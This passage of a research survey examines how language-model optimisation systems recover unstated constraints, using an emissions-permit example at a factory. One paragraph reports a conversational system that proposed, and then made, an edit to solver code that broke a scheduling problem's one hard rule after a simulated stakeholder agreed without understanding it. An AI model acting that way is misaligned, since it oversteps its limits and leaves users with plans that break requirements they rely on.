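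Ranking the questions brought no clear benefit. The average over the seven benchmarks was 66.4% with importance scores and 66.1% without them, and the released version of SAILOR leaves them off by default. The test should have favoured ranking, because the researchers had used much the same measures of importance to choose which numbers to hide. One likely reason for the lack of benefit is that SAILOR had a budget of 30 questions and needed fewer than six on average. If it could usually ask about every guess, the order would hardly matter. Ranking might be more useful with a user who answers only two questions.

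A missing constraint can also distort the ranking by making a guessed value look much less important than it is. In the plant's shorter formulation, which omits the permit, the solver leaves line B idle, so a small change to line B's guessed price of $6 per unit has no effect on the total cost. With the permit included, line B makes 500 units a day, so every extra dollar per unit adds $500 a day.

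A more serious problem is that SAILOR looks for guessed numbers, and a missing constraint leaves none to find. If the owner gives both costs, every cost and quantity in the shorter formulation comes from the request, so nothing triggers a question about emissions. SAILOR could help only if the model added an emissions constraint for the permit unprompted, using invented figures. It would then flag the two emission rates and the limit, and the owner could correct them.

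### Showing the user a plan

People may find it easier to object to a proposed plan than to list their requirements in advance. Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026), in *Let's Have a Conversation*, tested this with a simplified version of a real problem from San Francisco. Ten schools each need one of three start times, which gives 59,049 possible schedules.

In one study, 436 simulated stakeholders, such as parents, principals and transport coordinators, each had a hidden scoring rule. The rule combined the start time at one school, the largest number of students starting at once and the average change from current start times. The stakeholders spoke like ordinary people, with remarks such as "mornings are hard for our families", and could privately check how well each proposed schedule met their preferences.

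The optimisation system found a best possible schedule for the stakeholder in 16.7% of cases when the exchange was limited to one message from the stakeholder and one reply. The rate rose to 26.3% when the researchers told stakeholders to share everything in their first message. In full conversations, which took 6.5 turns on average, the rate was 65.1%.

Drossman and colleagues attribute the improvement to stakeholders discovering what they want. For example, a stakeholder might ask for a later start and mention crowding only after seeing a schedule in which too many schools start at once. But a conversation also lets the system try more schedules, and the researchers scored the best one from the whole conversation, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra attempts.

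OR-Clarify offers a little support for the idea that the proposals themselves matter. Ge and colleagues adapted the same conversational approach for this benchmark but removed the solver, so the simulated user had no schedules to react to. It succeeded 48.9% of the time, barely above the 47.2% for a model with no special method. The benchmark's task is too different from the original one for a direct comparison.

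A proposal helps only if the user can see what is wrong with it. A principal who wants a later start can find the school on the schedule, but the plant's plan doesn't list its solvent emissions. The simulated stakeholders could also privately check whether a schedule was as good as it could be, which no owner can do.

Conversations can also remove a constraint. In one version of the experiment, the system edited the solver code directly. While talking to a simulated principal who wanted a later start, it suggested letting some schools go without a start time to show how tight the schedule was. The principal agreed, apparently without realising that this broke the problem's one hard rule, and the system then exempted a school from the rule. A version limited to four ready-made editing tools couldn't do this because none of the tools could change that rule. The limited version also found a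 best schedule more often, in 65.1% of conversations compared with 54.8%.

### Simulated and real users

The simulated users in these studies know the answers. In SAILOR's tests, the user gives the exact value even when asked only whether it is above or below some number. The plant's production planner couldn't give the exact value for the permit.

*The First Step of Decision Making* (She, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark with less reliable users. A language model rewrote complete problems as a person with limited knowledge might describe them, adding errors and hedged phrases such as "approximately 80". By the researchers' labels, 323 of the 414 test descriptions contain at least one error that nobody could correct from the text alone. For these, the simulated user may give complete, partial, uncertain, wrong or conflicting information, or none. If the system can't settle an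 essential point, it has to pass the problem to a person.

She and her colleagues use hedged phrases as clues to where an error might be. This is sensible when a user half-remembers a budget, but it won't work for the permit, because an owner who isn't thinking about emissions has no reason to hedge.

In all these tests, researchers chose what information to leave out. Ge and colleagues hid facts at random, while Sadeghi and colleagues hid the numbers that mattered most to the solution. People tend to omit what seems obvious or what hasn't occurred to them. A simulated user still has the hidden fact in its instructions, so any question that touches on the fact can bring it out. A person may need a much more specific question to remember a limit that the plant has never come close to.

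Studies that compare simulated users with real ones give further reason for caution, although they concern customer-service tasks. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language models playing users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The models gave more information at the start than the people did and objected less often when something went wrong. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Tests with simulated users underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones.

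The results for optimisation could overstate or understate how much asking recovers. Real users may not know the answer, or may lose patience after three questions. But they can volunteer information, which the user in OR-Clarify never does. If a model asked whether line A could make all 1,000 units, a real owner might reply that it could, but that the permit doesn't allow that many.

The test of *LAPPI*, which helps non-experts set up optimisation problems, did involve real users. Twelve people each planned three day trips in cities they had never visited, two with LAPPI and one with ordinary tools such as Google Maps and ChatGPT. All 24 LAPPI plans kept to the ten-hour limit, while four of the 12 plans made with ordinary tools exceeded it. Participants also found LAPPI easier and more efficient.

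LAPPI's designers decided in advance which constraints a trip needs, and a form asks for the maximum time, so users don't have to remember to state such limits. This works well for limits that apply to almost every trip, but it covers only what the designers anticipated. If a traveller said "I might run out of money", the system would have nowhere to put a budget. The paper leaves that to future work.

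Other studies with real users measured different things. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), 131 people refined plans for scenarios the researchers had written, and earned a bonus based on their plans' scores. *Cooperative Design Optimization through Natural Language Interaction* (2025) compared designers who steered an optimiser in ordinary language with designers who marked off areas it should avoid. The comparison focused on mental effort and trust. No published study appears to have had a model question people about a decision of their own and counted how many of their unstated constraints reached the formulation.

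## What can restore the missing limits without asking?

A company can exactly restore a limit like the solvent permit by keeping its rules on file and attaching them to every formulation. Without questioning the user, a system can also borrow constraints from well-known types of problem, infer limits from past decisions, or stay close to what the user already does. Borrowing mostly restores structural constraints. Inferring limits from past decisions or staying close to current practice can keep a plan legal without revealing that a permit exists.

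| Approach | What it needs | What it can supply | Example result for the plant's order of 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known problem types | A standard problem that resembles this one | Structural constraints | 1,000 on line A, $4,000, illegal |
| Rules on file | Somebody to record each rule and its figures | Any limit the organisation has recorded | 500 on each line, $5,500, legal |
| Past decisions | A record of acceptable plans | A region that past plans show to be safe | 480 on line A, 520 on line B, $5,560, legal |
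| Limits on change | A current plan that is acceptable | Less risk of a breach, but no specific limit | 450 on line A, 550 on line B, $5,650, legal |

### Constraints from known types of problem

Many optimisation problems are variants of a few standard ones, and textbooks list the constraints that each standard one needs. *Opt-Verifier* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding how much water can flow through a network of reservoirs. GPT-4o mini left out the rule that the water entering an intermediate reservoir must equal the water leaving it. When the researchers prompted the model to formulate the standard "maximum flow" problem, it included the rule.

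Their system, Opt-Verifier, does this in fixed steps. A language model first writes an outline that names the general type of problem, the particular variant and the constraints it should have. The model then writes the formulation using the outline. A second call converts the formulation back into an outline, and a third compares the two outlines. Two more calls describe the solver's plan in words and look for contradictions. In one case, the plan shipped goods from closed warehouses, which showed that the formulation lacked a constraint allowing only open warehouses to ship.

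With GPT-4o mini, Opt-Verifier raised average accuracy over five benchmarks from 32.7% to 64.3%. On IndustryOR it scored 45%, compared with 34% when the model wrote the formulation without the outline and 29% without the comparison of outlines. The comparison was weaker on constraints, catching 67% of the constraint errors that language models had made and 83% of the errors in variables. The check on the plan caught 79% of the constraint errors.

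Microsoft's OptiMind uses a library of about 200 hints, sorted into 53 problem types. For part of the library, optimisation experts examined cases where a model's answer differed from the reference answer, and wrote a short rule whenever the model was at fault. One hint for transport problems is to use an inequality when total supply exceeds total demand. The experts' hints raised various models' accuracy in a single attempt by 0.9 to 5.6 percentage points on IndustryOR and by 3.3 to 12.1 points on the complex part of MAMO.

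Neither system would be likely to find the plant's permit, because a standard production problem doesn't have one and making 1,000 units on line A doesn't contradict anything in the request. Somebody could add a hint about permits to OptiMind's library, but the model applies a hint only when the problem statement contains the relevant condition. For example, it uses a hint about late deliveries only if the text explicitly allows them. This stops the model from adding constraints that don't belong, but it would also stop it from using the permit hint, because the owner never mentions emissions.

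### Rules kept on file

A permit or a spending limit rarely changes from one request to the next, so a system shouldn't have to rediscover it each time. The plant's environmental officer could record it once:

```
for any plan that sets daily output on lines A and B:
    2 × (output of A) + 0.5 × (output of B) ≤ 1,250 kg
```

Ordinary code could then add this line to every formulation before the solver runs, so the production planner wouldn't need to know the figures, or even that the permit exists. Code is also more reliable than a prompt that lists the rule among many others, since Yang and colleagues found that models miss more requirements as the list grows.

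No published study appears to have measured how many missing limits such a file restores. The closest feature in Opt-Verifier is for large data sets, where the language model writes code to load costs and capacities from files or databases instead of copying the figures itself. This supplies numbers for constraints the model has already written, but the plant also needs the missing constraint itself.

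The difficult part is connecting a rule to the variables in a new formulation. Suppose the language model counts output in batches of ten. The plan to make everything on line A then has *a* = 100, and the stored rule gives emissions of 200 kg instead of 2,000, so the illegal plan passes. Some formulations also lack the variables that a rule needs, as with the ban on running line A at night. A cautious system would not solve a problem until somebody had resolved such a mismatch.

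This approach suits organisations that make similar decisions repeatedly and have somebody to maintain the file. A parent planning a children's party is unlikely to have such a file.

### Learning limits from past plans

If the plant has always obeyed its permit, its old production plans contain information about the limit, even if nobody wrote the limit down. According to *Learning Size Independent Constraint Models from Input Data* (2026), researchers have studied how to learn constraints from examples since the early 2000s. The field is called constraint acquisition. Some methods ask a user to classify new examples, while others learn from existing ones.

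ConAcq, a method that learns from existing examples, starts with a list of possible constraints. It eliminates those that conflict with acceptable plans and adds those needed to rule out unacceptable ones, as *Overcoming Over-Fitting in Constraint Acquisition via Query-Driven Interactive Refinement* (2025) explains. The plant probably has no record of unacceptable plans, but *Partial Queries for Constraint Acquisition* (2020) describes a learner called Arnold that needs only acceptable ones. Arnold produces an integer program, a formulation whose variables are whole numbers.

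Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, present an algorithm, CoCoRL, that also learns from acceptable behaviour alone. They developed it for reinforcement learning, but the same geometry works for the plant. Suppose that the records cover three legal days:

| Order | Line A | Line B | Solvent, which nobody recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
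| 600 | 600 | 0 | 1,200 kg |
| 1,000 | 400 | 600 | 1,100 kg |
| 1,100 | 450 | 650 | 1,225 kg |

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Describe each past plan by a list of numbers, called features. Here the features are the two outputs, so the plans are (600, 0), (400, 600) and (450, 650).
2. Take every weighted average of these plans. On a graph, the three plans are the corners of a triangle, and the averages fill it. Mathematicians call this region the convex hull.
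3. Write the edges of the region as constraints.
4. Add these constraints to the new problem and solve it.

For the plant, the third step gives:

```
13a + 3b ≤ 7,800
3a + b ≥ 1,800
b − a ≤ 200
```

With an order for 1,000 units, the solver now assigns 480 to line A and 520 to line B. This plan combines 20% of the first day's plan with 80% of the third's. It costs $5,560, which is $240 less than the usual split and only $60 more than the best legal plan. The plant has never used this plan, but it is legal, with emissions of 1,220 kg.

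This happens because emissions are a weighted sum of the two outputs, so averaging plans averages their emissions in the same proportions. If every past plan emitted at most 1,250 kg, no average of them can emit more. The argument works for any number of limits of this form, and the system needs no information about solvent. Lindner and colleagues also prove that the region can't safely be any larger without further assumptions, because for any plan outside it, some set of limits would fit all the past behaviour and still forbid that plan.

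The drawback of this guarantee is that the algorithm treats habits and accidents as limits. The first of the three constraints roughly matches the permit, but the other two reflect only which days happened to be in the records. They rule out making all 1,000 units on line B, which is legal, and allow no plan for an order below 600 units or above 1,100. If the records contained only the usual split, the region would be a single point and no other split would be allowed.

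In a driving simulator, Lindner and colleagues learned constraints from cars turning left and right at a junction, then used them to train a car to drive straight on. Whenever training found a solution that met the learned constraints, the car drove safely. But the method needed about 200 demonstrations to perform well, and sometimes it found no solution and defaulted to stopping the car before the junction.

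The guarantee also depends on the features. Daily totals, for example, can't reveal a night-time ban. Some choices can't be averaged sensibly, since a party can't have half a pony ride and half a magician. The past plans must also be acceptable. If the plant had once made 1,000 units on line A without anybody noticing the breach, that day's record would make the illegal plan look safe. *Guided Bottom-Up Interactive Constraint Acquisition* (2023) reports that ConAcq and two other learners also aren't robust to errors in the labelled data.

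Ofoghi, Mak-Hau and Yearwood (2021) argue in *A Knowledge Representation Approach to Automated Mathematical Modelling* that most users have no feasible or infeasible examples from which to learn constraints, and that an incomplete set is likely to produce invalid ones.

### Clues in what people chose not to do

A system can infer more from a record if it also knows what people were trying to achieve. If line A is cheaper and the plant keeps using line B, something may be stopping it from switching. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) turns this reasoning into an algorithm. The algorithm predicts how people would behave without any hidden constraints and compares this with what they did. From a list of candidates, it picks the constraint that rules out the most predicted behaviour without ruling out anything in the record.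 It repeats this until another constraint would barely improve the match.

The list of candidate constraints has to be restricted, because otherwise the best match would be to forbid everything that nobody had done. Even then, the results can be rough. In a test with 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor, the algorithm detected the obstacle but missed some of the squares it covered and wrongly marked three others.

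The usual split at the plant suggests that line A can make no more than 400 units. Assuming this limit would keep the plan legal, but the algorithm couldn't determine whether the reason was a permit, a worn machine or habit. Even without records, the present state of the plant offers a similar clue, since the owner has kept a more expensive line in working order, presumably for a reason.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the stated objective as evidence about the true goal. People choose an objective with certain situations in mind, so it may be a poor guide in others. The method assumes that designers tend to pick objectives that produce good behaviour in the original setting, then infers which true goals would fit that choice (*Active Inverse Reward Design*, 2018). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the result to plan cautiously in new settings.

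Suppose the owner first asked for the cheapest plan when every order was for 600 units or fewer. The cheapest plan was legal anyway, so an owner who cares about the permit and one who has no permit could both have made that request. When an order for 1,000 units arrives, a cautious system would look for a plan acceptable in both cases. But it can do this only if it considers that the owner might care about solvent.

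### Staying close to current practice

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising an incomplete objective can leave a person worse off. One remedy they propose is to keep everything the objective doesn't mention at its present level. Any improvement in the objective is then a real improvement for the person, because nothing else has changed.

At the plant, this would mean keeping emissions at 1,100 kg, the amount the usual split emits. For an order of 1,000 units, no other split emits exactly that amount, so the plan would be safe but save nothing. Somebody would also have to know to hold solvent constant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the full set of things to hold constant is presumably large and unknown, which makes the remedy hard to implement.

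A simpler rule caps how far the decisions can move. If line A's output can change by at most 50 units from its usual 400, the solver chooses 450, which costs $5,650 and emits 1,175 kg. This plan is legal even if nobody thought of solvent. But a cap of 150 units would allow an illegal plan that emits 1,325 kg, and only somebody who knew the permit could say that 100 was the largest safe change. Small changes also add up if each day's plan becomes the starting point for the next, so even a cap of 50 units lets the plant break its permit on the third day.

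A regular review could catch this drift. In another of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies, the person updates the objective at fixed intervals while the robot changes the world slowly. They prove that each step leaves the person better off if the steps are small enough, the robot doesn't waste resources, and the objective includes whatever currently matters most to the person relative to the resources it uses. If the robot might waste resources, the policy with the best worst case is to switch it off immediately. In their model, combining regular updates with the rule that unmentioned things stay constant leads to the best possible state. In practice, the owner would have to look at solvent readings as well as costs.

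Some researchers prefer to penalise change instead of forbidding it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite a 2017 proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein for a large penalty based on how different the world is likely to be from one in which the AI system had never existed. A crude version at the plant would charge the solver for every unit it moves from line B to line A. As with a charge on solvent, the result is all or nothing: the solver moves as many units as it can if the charge is below $3 a unit, and none if it is above. With a charge that rises with the square of the change, the solver can settle in between. For example, a charge of 0.015(*a* − 400)² dollars leads to exactly 500 units on line A, but choosing 0.015 to get that result requires knowing the permit.

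### What a wrong limit costs

Adding a limit can be risky if the language model has to guess its value. Suppose the model correctly guesses that the plant has a permit but sets it at 800 kg. The solver's plan then makes 200 units on line A and 800 on line B and costs $6,400 a day, which is $900 more than necessary. If the guess is below 500 kg, no plan is feasible, because even using line B alone emits 500 kg. If the guess is 1,700 kg, the plan breaks the real permit even though the formulation now includes a permit constraint.

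A correct rule can also be applied to the wrong plant. A plant that captures all its solvent could legally use line A for everything, so applying the permit's limit there would cost it $1,500 a day.

Still, a wrong limit is easier to find than a missing one. The 800 kg figure is in the formulation, and the solver can report it as a binding constraint with a shadow price of $2 per kilogram. An owner who sees that has good reason to check the number.

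Bad guidance can do harm that is harder to trace. OptiMind's library also includes hints that a stronger model generated from the mistakes of GPT-OSS-20B, a small model from OpenAI. With only these hints, GPT-5's single-attempt accuracy on IndustryOR fell from 82.7% to 65.7%. Five rounds of solver feedback raised it to 77.8%, still below the 83.2% it reached without hints. The researchers had tuned the hints for the smaller model, which may explain the drop.

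### Limits that the solver may break

One compromise is to add a guessed limit as a soft constraint, which the solver can break if necessary. Goel, Alimohammadi and Daw (2026), in *ASTOR*, consider two ways to do this. For a guessed permit of 800 kg, let *v* be the number of kilograms by which a plan exceeds it:

```
weighted penalty     minimise 4a + 7b + w × v
strict priority      minimise v first, then 4a + 7b
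```

The penalty, like a charge on solvent, works only if it is high enough. If *w* is below the shadow price of $2, breaking the limit saves more than it costs, so the solver puts everything on line A. If *w* is above $2, the solver keeps to the guessed limit and returns the $6,400 plan. Strict priority also gives the $6,400 plan, because no saving can justify a breach. Strict priority helps when the guess is impossible to meet. With a guess of 400 kg, a hard constraint leaves no feasible plan, while with a soft one the solver puts everything on line B and reports that the plan is 100 kg over.

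In ASTOR, a language model writes the problem in a formal language that separates hard constraints from soft ones and records their priorities. Ordinary code then translates this into a program for the solver. Goel and colleagues tested ASTOR on 355 problems with soft constraints, mostly about travel and nurses' shifts. It solved 88.5%, compared with 84.8% for the next best method. On a set of 75 problems with ordered preferences, it made six errors. In five of them, it gave up preferences to reduce cost because it had added the penalties to the cost, and the savings outweighed the penalties, as can happen at the plant.

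These problems state their preferences in words such as "must" and "prefers", so the results don't show whether a model would add a preference that nobody mentioned. A permit that the plant is known to hold should be a hard constraint, since no saving makes an illegal plan acceptable. Soft constraints are more useful for guessed limits. Even if the best plan incurs the penalty, the solver's output can show that it exceeds the guess by 1,200 kg of solvent, which a result listing only units and dollars would omit.
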